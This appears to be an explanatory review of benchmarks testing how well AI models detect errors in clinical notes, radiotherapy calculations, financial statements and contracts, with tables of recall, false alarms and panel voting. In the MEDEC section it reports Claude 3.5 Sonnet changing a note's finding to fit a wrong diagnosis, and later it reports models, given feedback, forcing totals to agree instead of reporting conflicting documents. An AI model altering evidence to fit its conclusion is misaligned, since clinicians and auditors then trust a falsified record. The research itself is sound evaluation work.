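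Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical board exams. Annotators took a multiple-choice question and wrote one of its wrong answers into the patient's story as if it were fact. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington State. Medical students planted an error in half of these. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a careful reader could in principle catch it without seeing the patient.

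*Overview of the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 Shared Task on Medical Error Detection*, by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, describes a contest in which seventeen teams built systems to detect errors in clinical notes. The MEDEC researchers then tested general-purpose language models and two doctors. Of the 925 texts in the test set, 51% contained an error, so a checker that always answered "error" would be right 51% of the time.

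| | Right about whether there is an error | Right about which sentence, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-mini | 69.1% | 59.7% |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1% | 35.4% |

Both doctors outperformed every 2024 model, though Doctor 2 did so only narrowly. The doctors read 569 of the 925 texts, and the published percentages suggest that they split them, one reading about 255 and the other about 310. With samples this small, chance could move either doctor's score by about five points, so Doctor 1's lead over the best model is probably real, but Doctor 2's could easily be luck.

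The models also differed in ways that accuracy doesn't show. The results for each type of error imply that o1-preview found 95% of the errors but also flagged 62% of the correct texts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63% and flagged 22%. Claude had higher accuracy, but o1-preview may have been better at telling correct texts from incorrect ones. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for the suspicion scores, o1-preview would have judged about 75% of the texts correctly if it had flagged fewer of them, while Claude was already close to its best possible accuracy of about 71%.

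### When the answer key is debatable

In one MEDEC text, a 23-year-old man suddenly loses consciousness while pitching in a baseball game. The findings point to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, but the planted diagnosis is aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Both doctors corrected the diagnosis, as did four OpenAI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the wrong diagnosis and changed a finding to fit it. It replaced the statement that there were no audible murmurs with a description of the murmur that aortic stenosis typically causes, which left the text with two errors instead of one.

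Another text describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and a low blood count. The planted error is a test for hidden blood in her stool in place of the answer key's referral for an endoscopy. Neither the doctors nor the models found it. Doctor 1 asked for an HPV test instead, Doctor 2 and Claude called the text correct, and several OpenAI models deleted her vitamin B12 from the text.

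An exam question asks for the *best* next step, so a wrong answer may only be second best. When that answer is written into a note, it can look like something a reasonable doctor might do. Some of the misses on MEDEC are probably disagreements about which step is best, so 100% may not be a sensible target.

### Telling the model to flag less

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, February 2026) reports results for newer models on the same 925 texts. With MEDEC's original prompt, all four commercial models tested scored below the 70.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a year older. MediFact, a contest entry, had scored higher still, at 73.7%. *MedErrBench* (2026) describes it as a conventional classifier combined with a question-answering module.

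The researchers then used a program called GEPA to improve the prompt automatically. GPT-5 judged small batches of exam-based training texts. A second copy of GPT-5 rewrote the prompt based on which verdicts were wrong, the faulty sentences and their corrections. The program tested each new prompt on a separate set of texts, kept every prompt that did best on at least one text, and repeated the process. The table gives the share of texts each reader judged correctly.

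| | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Grok 4, original prompt | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, original prompt | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, original prompt | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |

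GPT-5 ended up between the two doctors overall but below both on the hospital notes. It was the only commercial model whose prompt the researchers optimised, so the table can't show which of the four is best. Qwen3-32B, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers, rose from 57.8% to 69.0%.

These percentages measure accuracy, which improved because the models raised fewer false alarms. Their recall fell slightly. With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B had flagged 76% of the correct exam-based texts. The optimised prompt for GPT-5 contained instructions to be conservative and not to treat acceptable variations in practice as errors, along with a few medical facts, such as which bacterium usually infects the valves on the right side of the heart.

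Most of the gain may therefore have come from moving the threshold for flagging an error. With the original prompt, GPT-5's scores were almost identical to o1-preview's on both kinds of text. If GPT-5 was flagging errors as readily as o1-preview, a better threshold alone would have raised its accuracy to about 75%, which is roughly two thirds of the improvement. The gain carried over to the hospital notes even though GEPA had used only exam-based texts, so the new prompt had not simply adapted to the style of exam questions.

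### Two versions of one note

Zhang and Beheshti's paired test, published in August 2026, uses pairs of notes that differ by a single sentence. One note might name *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of a patient's infection, while the other correctly names *Haemophilus influenzae*. The model reviews each note without access to the other and reports whether it contains an error.

Each pair has four possible outcomes, all equally likely if the model guesses at random. The *both-correct rate* is the share of pairs in which the model judges both notes correctly. The figures for the two models below are approximate because they are calculated from published averages.

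| Flawed note | Correct note | Coin toss | Always "error" | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Cleared (both correct) | 25% | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 25% | 100% | 75% | 41% |
| Cleared | Cleared | 25% | 0% | 11% | 23% |
| Cleared | Flagged (both wrong) | 25% | 0% | 4% | 7% |

Many studies of error detection report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When half the notes contain an error, a model that always answers "error" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2, so

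F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 2/3

The model gets no pair right, even though that result looks like moderate skill. Real models came close to this. On the exam-based MEDEC texts, the three models with the highest F1 (all above 0.65) had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%, so a hospital that chose its checker by F1 would have picked one of them.

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 models on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The best, Qwen 3 32B, averaged 28.0%, followed by UltraMedical 70B at 25.7%. The other 13 each averaged less than 25%. All 15 were open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, far weaker than the strongest models available at the time. The researchers chose them because hospitals can run such models without sending patient data to an outside company.

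A model can get both notes in a pair right less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from coin tosses, and still do better than chance at telling the notes apart. Coin tosses are independent, but a model reading two nearly identical notes tends to give the same verdict on both, which makes it less likely to get both right and also less likely to get both wrong. Gemma 3 27B got both notes right in about 10% of pairs and both wrong in 4%, and for Qwen 3 32B the figures were 28% and 7%. The difference between the two rates equals Youden's J (recall minus the false alarm rate), which was about 0.06 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen. Both models could therefore tell the notes apart to some extent, though much too weakly for a clinic to rely on.

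The models also had to quote the words they thought were wrong. When a model flagged both versions of a MEDEC text, it quoted the planted error from the flawed one 70% of the time on average, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these double flags, the model also quoted the matching sentence from the correct note. Models may pick out a diagnosis or drug name in any note, right or wrong, because it is an obvious place for an error. Zhang and Beheshti accept that this may explain part of the result. Either way, a reviewer can't treat a well-chosen quotation as evidence that the flag is correct.

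Small changes in the set-up could reverse a model's tendency to flag or clear notes. When Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, seven of the 15 went from flagging most notes to clearing most in at least one set. UltraMedical 8B flagged 55% of the notes in one English set but only 27% of the Japanese notes, although more of the Japanese notes contained errors. Medical training helped in four of five comparisons. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, got 23% of pairs right, compared with 10% for the original.

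Stronger models do better on the paired test. Zhang and Beheshti ran GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from 2025, on the MEDEC pairs. It got 42.3% of them right, compared with 24.3% for the best open model, though its F1 of 0.66 was about the same as that of the open models that got 5% right. The share of pairs a model gets right can't be lower than its Youden's J, so the full GPT-5's accuracy of 81.6% with the optimised prompt implies that it would get at least about 60% of such pairs right.

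### Calculations with one right answer

The newest models have done best on medical calculations rather than notes. Nusrat released MedPhysBench in November 2026 to test models on work that medical physicists check for one another, such as calculating how much radiation a machine must deliver to give a tumour the prescribed dose. Software generates each problem and calculates the right answer, so no person or AI has to grade the replies.

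The checking part has two formats. In a worksheet check, the model gets a colleague's step-by-step calculation. In a result check, it gets only the final number and has to recalculate it. Both formats include all the patient and machine data, and half of the calculations contain one planted error. The table's last column gives the share of result-check flags that would mark a real error if only 1% of calculations were wrong.

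| Model | Recall, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Recall, result | False alarms, result | Flags right at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1.3% | 97.3% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.7% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | 0% | 97.3% | 1.3% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 2.0% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 4.0% | 20% |
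| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.3% | 2.0% | 98.7% | 10.7% | 9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90.0% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 12.0% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% | 4.7% | 96.7% | 24.7% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3% | 60.7% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 1% |

The first five models in the table found at least 96.7% of the planted errors in both formats, with at most 4% false alarms. The last four are among the seven models mentioned earlier, whose flags would be right at most 9% of the time at a 1% error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found as many errors as the leaders in both formats, so a buyer who compared only recall would see no difference between them.

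The two figures of 100% in the last column are uncertain because each model checked few correct results. GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results, but its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%. Nusrat calculates that as few as 28% of its flags could be right. For GPT-6 Astra, which checked only 75 correct results, the share could be as low as 16%.

A false alarm on a calculation can waste time and also introduce an error if someone accepts the proposed correction. In the result checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b raised 71 false alarms between them, each with a wrong "corrected" number.

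Most of the 150 planted errors were large. 85% changed the final result by at least 5%, and more than half changed it by over 20%. To estimate how much their size made the errors easier to catch, Nusrat built a checker that does no calculation and only flags unusual results. It caught 37% of the errors with 5% false alarms.

In a separate test of a subtler error, Nusrat removed a correction for distance from 20 calculations and gave them to six models. The correction is needed because the machine's output in these problems is measured slightly farther from the radiation source than the centre of the tumour is. Leaving it out raises the dose by 3% to 6.5%.

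GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 detected the missing step in all 20 worksheets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 17 of the faulty worksheets, GPT-6 Luna accepted 16 and gpt-oss-120b accepted 18. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When it was given only the results, it accepted all 20 wrong ones and rejected 19 of the 20 right ones. A physicist who had made the same mistake would have taken the model's agreement as confirmation, which is the extreme case of two checkers sharing an error.

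But models that used the correction in their own calculations sometimes missed its absence in someone else's. GPT-6 Luna included it in 17 of its own 20 calculations but accepted most of the worksheets without it. Claude Opus 5.5 included it every time in its own calculations but accepted 6 of the 20 wrong results. Because Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, the test shows that such failures happen but not how often.

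MedPhysBench has no human scores for comparison, and outside physicists have not yet reviewed its problems. Nusrat works at Prime Intellect, which hosts the test and ran the models but did not develop any of them.

### From calculations to notes

Recall reached 97% or more on calculations, while open models failed most pairs of notes. This could be because notes are harder to check or because the open models are weaker. Gemma 3 27B, the only model tested on both, flagged 85% of the flawed notes and 79% of the correct ones. On the physics worksheets, it flagged 69% of the flawed ones and 61% of the correct ones. It was about equally poor at both tasks, which suggests that weaker models account for much of the gap. One model is limited evidence, but the five strongest checkers in MedPhysBench, which neither study tested on notes, might do far better on them than a hospital would expect from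 the published scores for older models.

Still, calculations are unusually easy to check. Each MedPhysBench problem includes every input, and those inputs are taken as true. Nusrat planted no errors in them, although past radiotherapy accidents have involved wrong data entered into a correct calculation. A clinical note consists largely of inputs, such as the dose a patient reported taking, and recalculation can't confirm those.

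People also agree less about what a correct note is. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how much each fact in a consultation mattered, the models agreed barely more often than by chance until the researchers wrote detailed grading rules. Some of the calculations had this problem too. MedPhysBench marked nine of its best models' answers wrong, but four of those followed the official report on radiation shielding on points that the test's problems had misstated or left open.

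A doctor's note may already contain errors before a tester plants any. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Their audit found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. They corrected the notes before planting errors, so that flagging an existing error would not count as a false alarm.

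Fox and colleagues tested the checkers on 500 pairs of notes, each containing a flawed note and the same note without the flaw. The checkers could see the transcript and gave each note a score. A pair counted as correct if the flawed note scored lower, which would happen half the time by chance. When a detail had been added or changed, the checkers got 79% to 94% of pairs right, depending on their design. When a detail had been left out, they got 50% to 63%. These results suggest that checking altered statements in notes is feasible when the source is available, but that a checker's success at this is little indication of how well it finds omissions.

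Clinical notes differ most clearly from calculations when something is left out. A model can find a factor missing from a physicist's calculation by recalculating, but it can't find an allergy missing from a note that way. Fox and colleagues tested two methods that first list the facts in the transcript. The better one found 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. The other found 24.6%, with a rate of 2.7%. Both failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, for instance when the examination section lacked a finding that the doctor's conclusion still relied on. About a third of the facts in real notes appear more than once.

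Checks on what an AI system does for a patient can also miss omissions. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test with faults planted in the records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults. The automatic grader that came with the tasks caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

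## Tests of AI on errors planted in financial statements and accounts

A company's accounts state many figures more than once, and most of the others are sums or differences of nearby figures, so a checker can test much of a set of accounts without any other source. In a test of 14 language models, published in May 2026, most models found nearly every planted error, but nine also reported errors in at least 95% of the correct accounts.

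### What a checker can test

Annual accounts contain three main statements. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (assets), what it owes (liabilities) and the remainder, which belongs to the shareholders (equity). The income statement starts with the year's revenue and ends with net income, or profit. The cash flow statement shows why the company's cash rose or fell.

The simplest check is whether the figures within one statement add up. A checker can also test the links between statements. Net income should match on the income statement and the cash flow statement, and the cash at the end of the cash flow statement should match the cash on the balance sheet. Retained earnings, the past profits that the company has kept, should grow by net income minus dividends. Each year's opening balances should match the previous year's closing balances. The statements should also agree with the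 ledger, the company's record of its transactions, and the ledger should agree with the invoices and bank statements behind it. These last two checks require the company's own records, but anyone with the published accounts can do the rest.

Each check needs a tolerance, because companies round their figures. Suppose a balance sheet in millions of dollars shows assets of 120,001, liabilities of 80,000 and equity of 40,000. Assets should equal liabilities plus equity, but here they are $1 million higher. If the exact liabilities are 80,000.4 and the exact equity is 40,000.4, the exact assets are 120,000.8, and the company has rounded all three figures correctly. But the page would look the same if the exact assets were 120,000.2 and someone had typed 120,001 instead of 120,000.

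Rounding moves each of the three figures by at most half a million, so it can explain a gap of 1 million but not one of 2 million. If companies rounded every figure separately, about a quarter of correct balance sheets would show a gap of 1 million. Telling these gaps from real errors requires the ledger. Without it, a checker must either flag every gap of 1 million and raise many false alarms, or ignore them all and miss any real error of that size.

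The right tolerance also depends on how many lines are added and the unit they are rounded to. A total of ten lines, each rounded to the nearest million, can be out by as much as 5 million without any error. But if the balance sheet is in thousands, a gap of 1 million is a thousand units, which is far too large to be explained by rounding.

### False alarms on correct accounts

Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, tested language models on the annual accounts of 43 large US companies from the S&P 500. Panda rebuilt each company's three financial statements from the machine-readable data in its filing, with about 37 figures for the current year. Panda then planted an error in some copies by changing one figure by 0.5% to 25%. The main comparison used 43 correct sets of accounts and 62 with an error. In the prompt, Panda listed the checks to carry out and told the models to ignore differences of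 one rounding unit.

| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The seven models in the last row flagged all 105 sets of accounts, including the correct ones. They still scored 74% on F1, which was also misleading in the tests on clinical notes. Gemma 3 27B scored 61%, although it could tell some correct accounts from incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 can evidently read accounts, since it found 84% of the inconsistencies planted in quarterly reports in the FIND test.

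Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real differences between the figures. For Cisco, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, which Panda's shortened statements left out. GPT-4.1 cleared only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to roughly add up.

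The prompt encouraged this mistake. Its checklist included checking whether cash, customer debts and inventory add up to total current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment add up to total assets. Neither is true for most large companies, so a model that followed the checklist literally would flag almost every correct set. Panda acknowledges the problem and has written a prompt that warns about missing lines, but leaves comparing the prompts to later work. The checklist is probably not the only cause, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything when its prompt had no checklist. Still, a firm should expect fewer false alarms than these if it gives a model the complete accounts, though perhaps not if it gives the model an extract from a financial database.

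Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged every correct set, are newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and come from the same company. A firm that switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to either newer model, and changed nothing else, could have gone from no false alarms to a false alarm on every correct set.

The comparison includes no model newer than GPT-5.5. The best models of autumn 2026 rework medical physics calculations almost perfectly, so they would probably miss few errors that arithmetic can expose. It is harder to guess whether they would allow for missing lines, because the models that flagged Cisco's accounts did the arithmetic correctly.

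### What rounding hides

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on how Panda planted the errors. Raising a figure of $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise shows whole millions. The model sometimes cited the decimals as evidence in its explanations. When Panda rounded the altered figures as a company would, the model's recall fell from 100% to 79%, or 49 of the 62 errors, though it still raised no false alarms. Qwen 3 235B's recall fell from 94% to 84%, while Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66%.

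Some of the 13 errors that Claude Sonnet 4 missed may have been impossible to find. If a shortened statement omits several current assets, a changed inventory figure may not contradict anything else on the page. Panda wrote a simple program for comparison, which had the same limit. It tested 15 relationships that always held in the correct accounts, and found 53% of the errors in the full collection without a false alarm. With 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

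Because the test included only 43 correct sets, Panda calculates that the model's actual false alarm rate could be as high as 8.2%. At that rate, if 1% of accounts had errors and the model flagged 79% of those, only about 9% of its flags would be right.

### Errors in the documents around the accounts

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* covers research reports, tender notices, insurance contracts and prospectuses, the documents that offer shares or bonds for sale. It leaves out balance sheets and income statements because checking them often requires extensive historical data. Its 973 documents, mostly in Chinese, contain 4,123 planted errors, or about four each. The researchers found a similar rate in a sample of 50 real documents, which contained 187 errors, an average of 3.7. More than half of those were errors that a reader without financial training could spot, such as an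 impossible date or a missing number.

Two second-year finance students checked 100 of the documents as a human comparison. An error counted as caught only if the reader picked out the right sentence and correctly named its type from a list of 15.

| Type of error | GPT-4o, precision | GPT-4o, recall | Students, precision | Students, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (such as "April 31") | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
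| Financial knowledge (such as a wrong term or law) | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
| Reasoning (such as contradictions and wrong sums) | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, found more errors than the students in every category, but well over half of its flags were wrong, compared with about one in six of the students' flags. Experienced reviewers might well have found more errors than the students did.

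The recall figures probably overstate GPT-4o's ability to find errors. GPT-4o wrote the planted errors itself, and the researchers then asked it whether each one was suitable before people made the final selection. This check may have removed errors that GPT-4o could not recognise. Natural errors that nobody had marked could have lowered its precision, but the students were scored the same way and at least 83% of their flags were correct, so unmarked errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap in precision.

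GPT-4o was weaker at arithmetic than the averages suggest. It found 90% of the wrong units but only 22% of the wrong calculations. One document with a planted calculation error gives the annual demand for hip joints as 285,995 and lists three types, with 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042 units. The last figure should be 10,428, but the error is noticeable only when the three figures are added up.

The models did much worse on longer documents. The best F1 score by any model was 58% to 60% on the short stock and industry reports, 45% on tender notices, 29% on legal documents, 17% on company bylaws, 15% on share prospectuses and 10% on bond prospectuses. The documents also differ in kind, so length may not explain the whole decline. The lowest scores are rough too, because the 24 longest documents, of 32,000 to 120,000 words, contain only 83 errors in total.

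GPT-5, released in 2025, did better on precision. On a separate set of 56 English documents, 57% of its flags were right, and it found 50% of the errors. Letting a model reason before it answers also helped, raising the F1 of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 27% to 43% on the Chinese documents.

### Finding an error and naming the rule it breaks

Checking the arithmetic cannot reveal an item in the wrong category. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, based on Apple's 2023 balance sheet. They move $29.5 billion that customers owe the company from current assets, which a company expects to turn into cash within a year, to non-current assets, and adjust both subtotals. The sums still add up, but current assets fall from $143.6 billion to $114.1 billion, against $145.3 billion of debts due within a year, so the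 company looks less able to pay its bills.

A checker needs accounting knowledge to notice that listing customers' debts under non-current assets may be an error. An auditor who wants the company to change it has to show which standard it breaks. The standard also determines the correction. If customers will not pay for several years, the debts may belong in non-current assets.

The researchers tested these steps separately on statements from S&P 500 companies, paired with invented lists of transactions. GPT-4, a 2023 model, planted the errors by removing a row, adding a row, changing a number or putting a row in the wrong category. The table shows how GPT-4 did as the auditor on 150 statements with one error each.

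| Step | Share right |
|---|---|
| Says that the statement contains an error | 100% |
| Names the type of error | 90% |
| Finds the row | 74% |
| Right accounting standard comes first in the search | 26% |
| Right standard is among the first five | 52% |
| Completes the whole audit | 4% |

The 100% in the first row is weak evidence, because the published prompt describes the model's input as "an incorrect financial statement". The researchers report that GPT-4 also found no errors in the correct statements, which is hard to reconcile with that wording unless they changed it for those cases. A separate search tool looked up the standards and may have caused some of the failures at that step. The last row counts a success only if every earlier step is right and the corrected statement matches the answer key almost exactly.

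GPT-4 found errors more often than it found the rule, but the opposite can also happen. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used errors that companies had made in real filings. US companies attach a standard label to each figure so that computers can read it, and a data-quality committee publishes rules that catch misused labels. One company, for instance, used the label for cash and cash equivalents where only cash was allowed.

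When the researchers asked models to find the wrong labels in part of a filing, GPT-4o named at least one correctly in 9% of cases. The best of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3, did so in 12%. In another task, they gave the models two labels with a faulty relationship between them and asked which of three faults it was. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. It could usually classify a fault it was shown, but the two tasks used different errors, so some of the gap between its scores may reflect how hard those errors were.

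In a third task, models had to give the figure that a company should have reported, and the best model got 14% right. This score is a poor measure of the models' arithmetic, because the researchers limited replies to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left little room for working, and even the best model often failed to give its answer in the required format.

### From invoices to a balance sheet

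An auditor must be able to trace a figure in published accounts back to the documents it came from. Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, tested AI models on this with bundles of invented invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax certificates. From each bundle, a model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce the balance sheet. In 230 of the 710 bundles, a planted contradiction made this impossible, and the right response was to report it and produce no accounts. In one of these, an invoice charged no sales tax because of the customer's exemption certificate, which had expired.

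Six models made 1,380 attempts at the contradictory bundles. They noticed that something was wrong in 1,110 of them (80%) and identified the right contradiction in 994 (72%). The share identified varied greatly by type: 98% for bank statements whose closing balance did not match the listed payments, 60% for invoices whose totals did not add up, and 23% for claims for tax refunds that the documents did not support. Some of the wrong answers are open to dispute, because an accountant who reviewed one example of each of the 23 types agreed that every contradiction was real but thought the official name was a loose fit for three.

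On the 480 bundles without a contradiction, GPT-5 did best, getting 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models recorded transactions better than they added them up. DeepSeek Chat reported the right balance sheet for 7% of the bundles, but 47% came out right when the researchers' program added up its entries. A company could avoid most of these addition errors by leaving the addition to accounting software.

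Software of that kind would not correct the citations to evidence. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries whose accounts and amount it got right. An auditor who follows such a citation finds a real invoice that does not support the entry. Telling the model to take more care over citations lowered the share by only 1.4 percentage points. Removing the irrelevant documents from the bundle lowered it by 26 points, which suggests that the model had trouble choosing among similar documents.

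Tumpati and colleagues also tried giving the models feedback. If the balance sheet disagreed with the entries, a program reported the size of the difference in each section, and the model had one chance to revise its answer. For three models, this raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 points. But the feedback also led models to miss more contradictions. Of the 23 contradictions in the smaller set, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 12 fewer, Qwen 3 235B 4 fewer and Gemini 3 Flash 3 fewer, though the last drop could be chance. A message about a difference in current assets directs attention to making the totals agree, when the model should instead report that the documents conflict and not produce totals yet.

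### Unusual entries and the rest of the audit

Auditors also search the ledger for suspicious entries. They run fixed rules called journal entry tests, which might pick out round amounts or entries made on a Sunday. In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) describe the false alarms from such rules as overwhelming. They tested language models, including Llama and Gemma, on invented ledgers and real anonymised ones. The language models did better than both the rules and older machine-learning methods.

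That is encouraging, but the rules are an easy standard to beat, and in a ledger with a million entries even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 false flags. Unusual entries can also be correct. A company may sell its headquarters only once, for example, and the sale will look unusual in the ledger even if the accountant recorded it correctly.

The reverse case, in which the accounts are consistent but false, is more dangerous. Suppose a company invents a $10 million sale on credit. The amount customers owe rises by $10 million, and so do profit and equity (ignoring tax), so the balance sheet still balances. The cash flow statement starts with $10 million more profit and subtracts $10 million for the unpaid invoice, which leaves cash unchanged. The accounts pass every check of sums and links, and they agree with the ledger because it contains the same false entry. Panda points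 out that real fraud typically involves coordinated changes like these, whereas the test used isolated errors, one at a time.

To catch the invented sale, an auditor has to look outside the accounts, for example by asking the customer to confirm the debt or by checking for a delivery record and a later payment. Regulators who inspect audit firms check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence of this kind. Other parts of the work have no known correct answer, such as judging whether the company's estimate of unpaid customer debts is reasonable, or whether an error is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to investors. Accountants often start from a threshold of 5%, but the US securities regulator warns against relying on any percentage alone, because a much smaller error can turn a reported loss into a profit.

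## Whether second passes, several models or fixed rules catch more

A better prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on clinical notes, and further training raised the score of Thomson Reuters' model on contracts. A firm can also add checks without changing the model, by repeating the question, asking other models, splitting up the document, making the model justify each error it suspects, or running a program that applies fixed rules. These methods differ greatly in how much they help. Voting among models does little to correct a mistake that most of them make, and a fixed rule catches only the errors it covers.

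### Repeated runs and majority votes

A language model's output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Asking ten times and taking the most common answer removes occasional mistakes, but it can't remove one the model makes most of the time. It also costs about ten times as much as asking once.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied one of these persistent mistakes, misreading words that a document defines in its own way. One distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause uses the word's usual meaning and wrongly answers that the distributor must report use of a similar name that is not on the list.

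The researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, 761 multiple-choice questions about invented workplace vocabularies, without giving it the definitions. It got 229 wrong. They then asked each question ten more times. In 93 of the 229 cases, all ten answers repeated the same mistake, and the majority vote was still wrong in 142 (62%). The model's stated confidence didn't help identify its mistakes either. When ordinary words had been given a new meaning, the model was if anything slightly more confident in its wrong answers.

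A second opinion from another company's model would have helped little. On 456 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra made about 83 errors. DeepSeek also got 78% of those 83 questions wrong, compared with the 29% expected if the two models had erred independently. It answered only about 18 of them correctly, and it got about 65 questions wrong that Astra had answered correctly. A lawyer who followed DeepSeek whenever the two disagreed would therefore have ended up with more errors than one who relied on Astra alone.

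Adding more models also helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information such a panel provides. Their ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

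effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.21, even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller benefit, with nine judges worth about two independent ones, and its best single judge outperformed the panel. Choosing better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

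In Wu and Xiao's test, supplying the missing definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%, whereas an explanation the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71%. On 1,500 questions about real contracts, supplying the definition corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors but also turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. The contract figures are rough, because a model drafted the answer key, and two other models both agreed with it on only 13 of 20 sampled questions. It is still risky for a product to show the model a few retrieved passages instead of the whole contract, because in Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

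### Splitting the document and testing each suspicion

Giving a model the whole document avoids that risk, but doesn't ensure the model connects the right passages. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, published in October 2026, compared several ways of searching the OpenAI Model Spec, the company's rulebook for how its models should behave. In the table, "with proof" means the model had to justify each report before making it.

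| Method | Reports | Real conflicts | Precision | Cost | Cost per real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 | – |
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 | – |
| Related rules together, direct question | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| Rules from one section together, with proof | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| Related rules together, with proof | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 | $11.12 |

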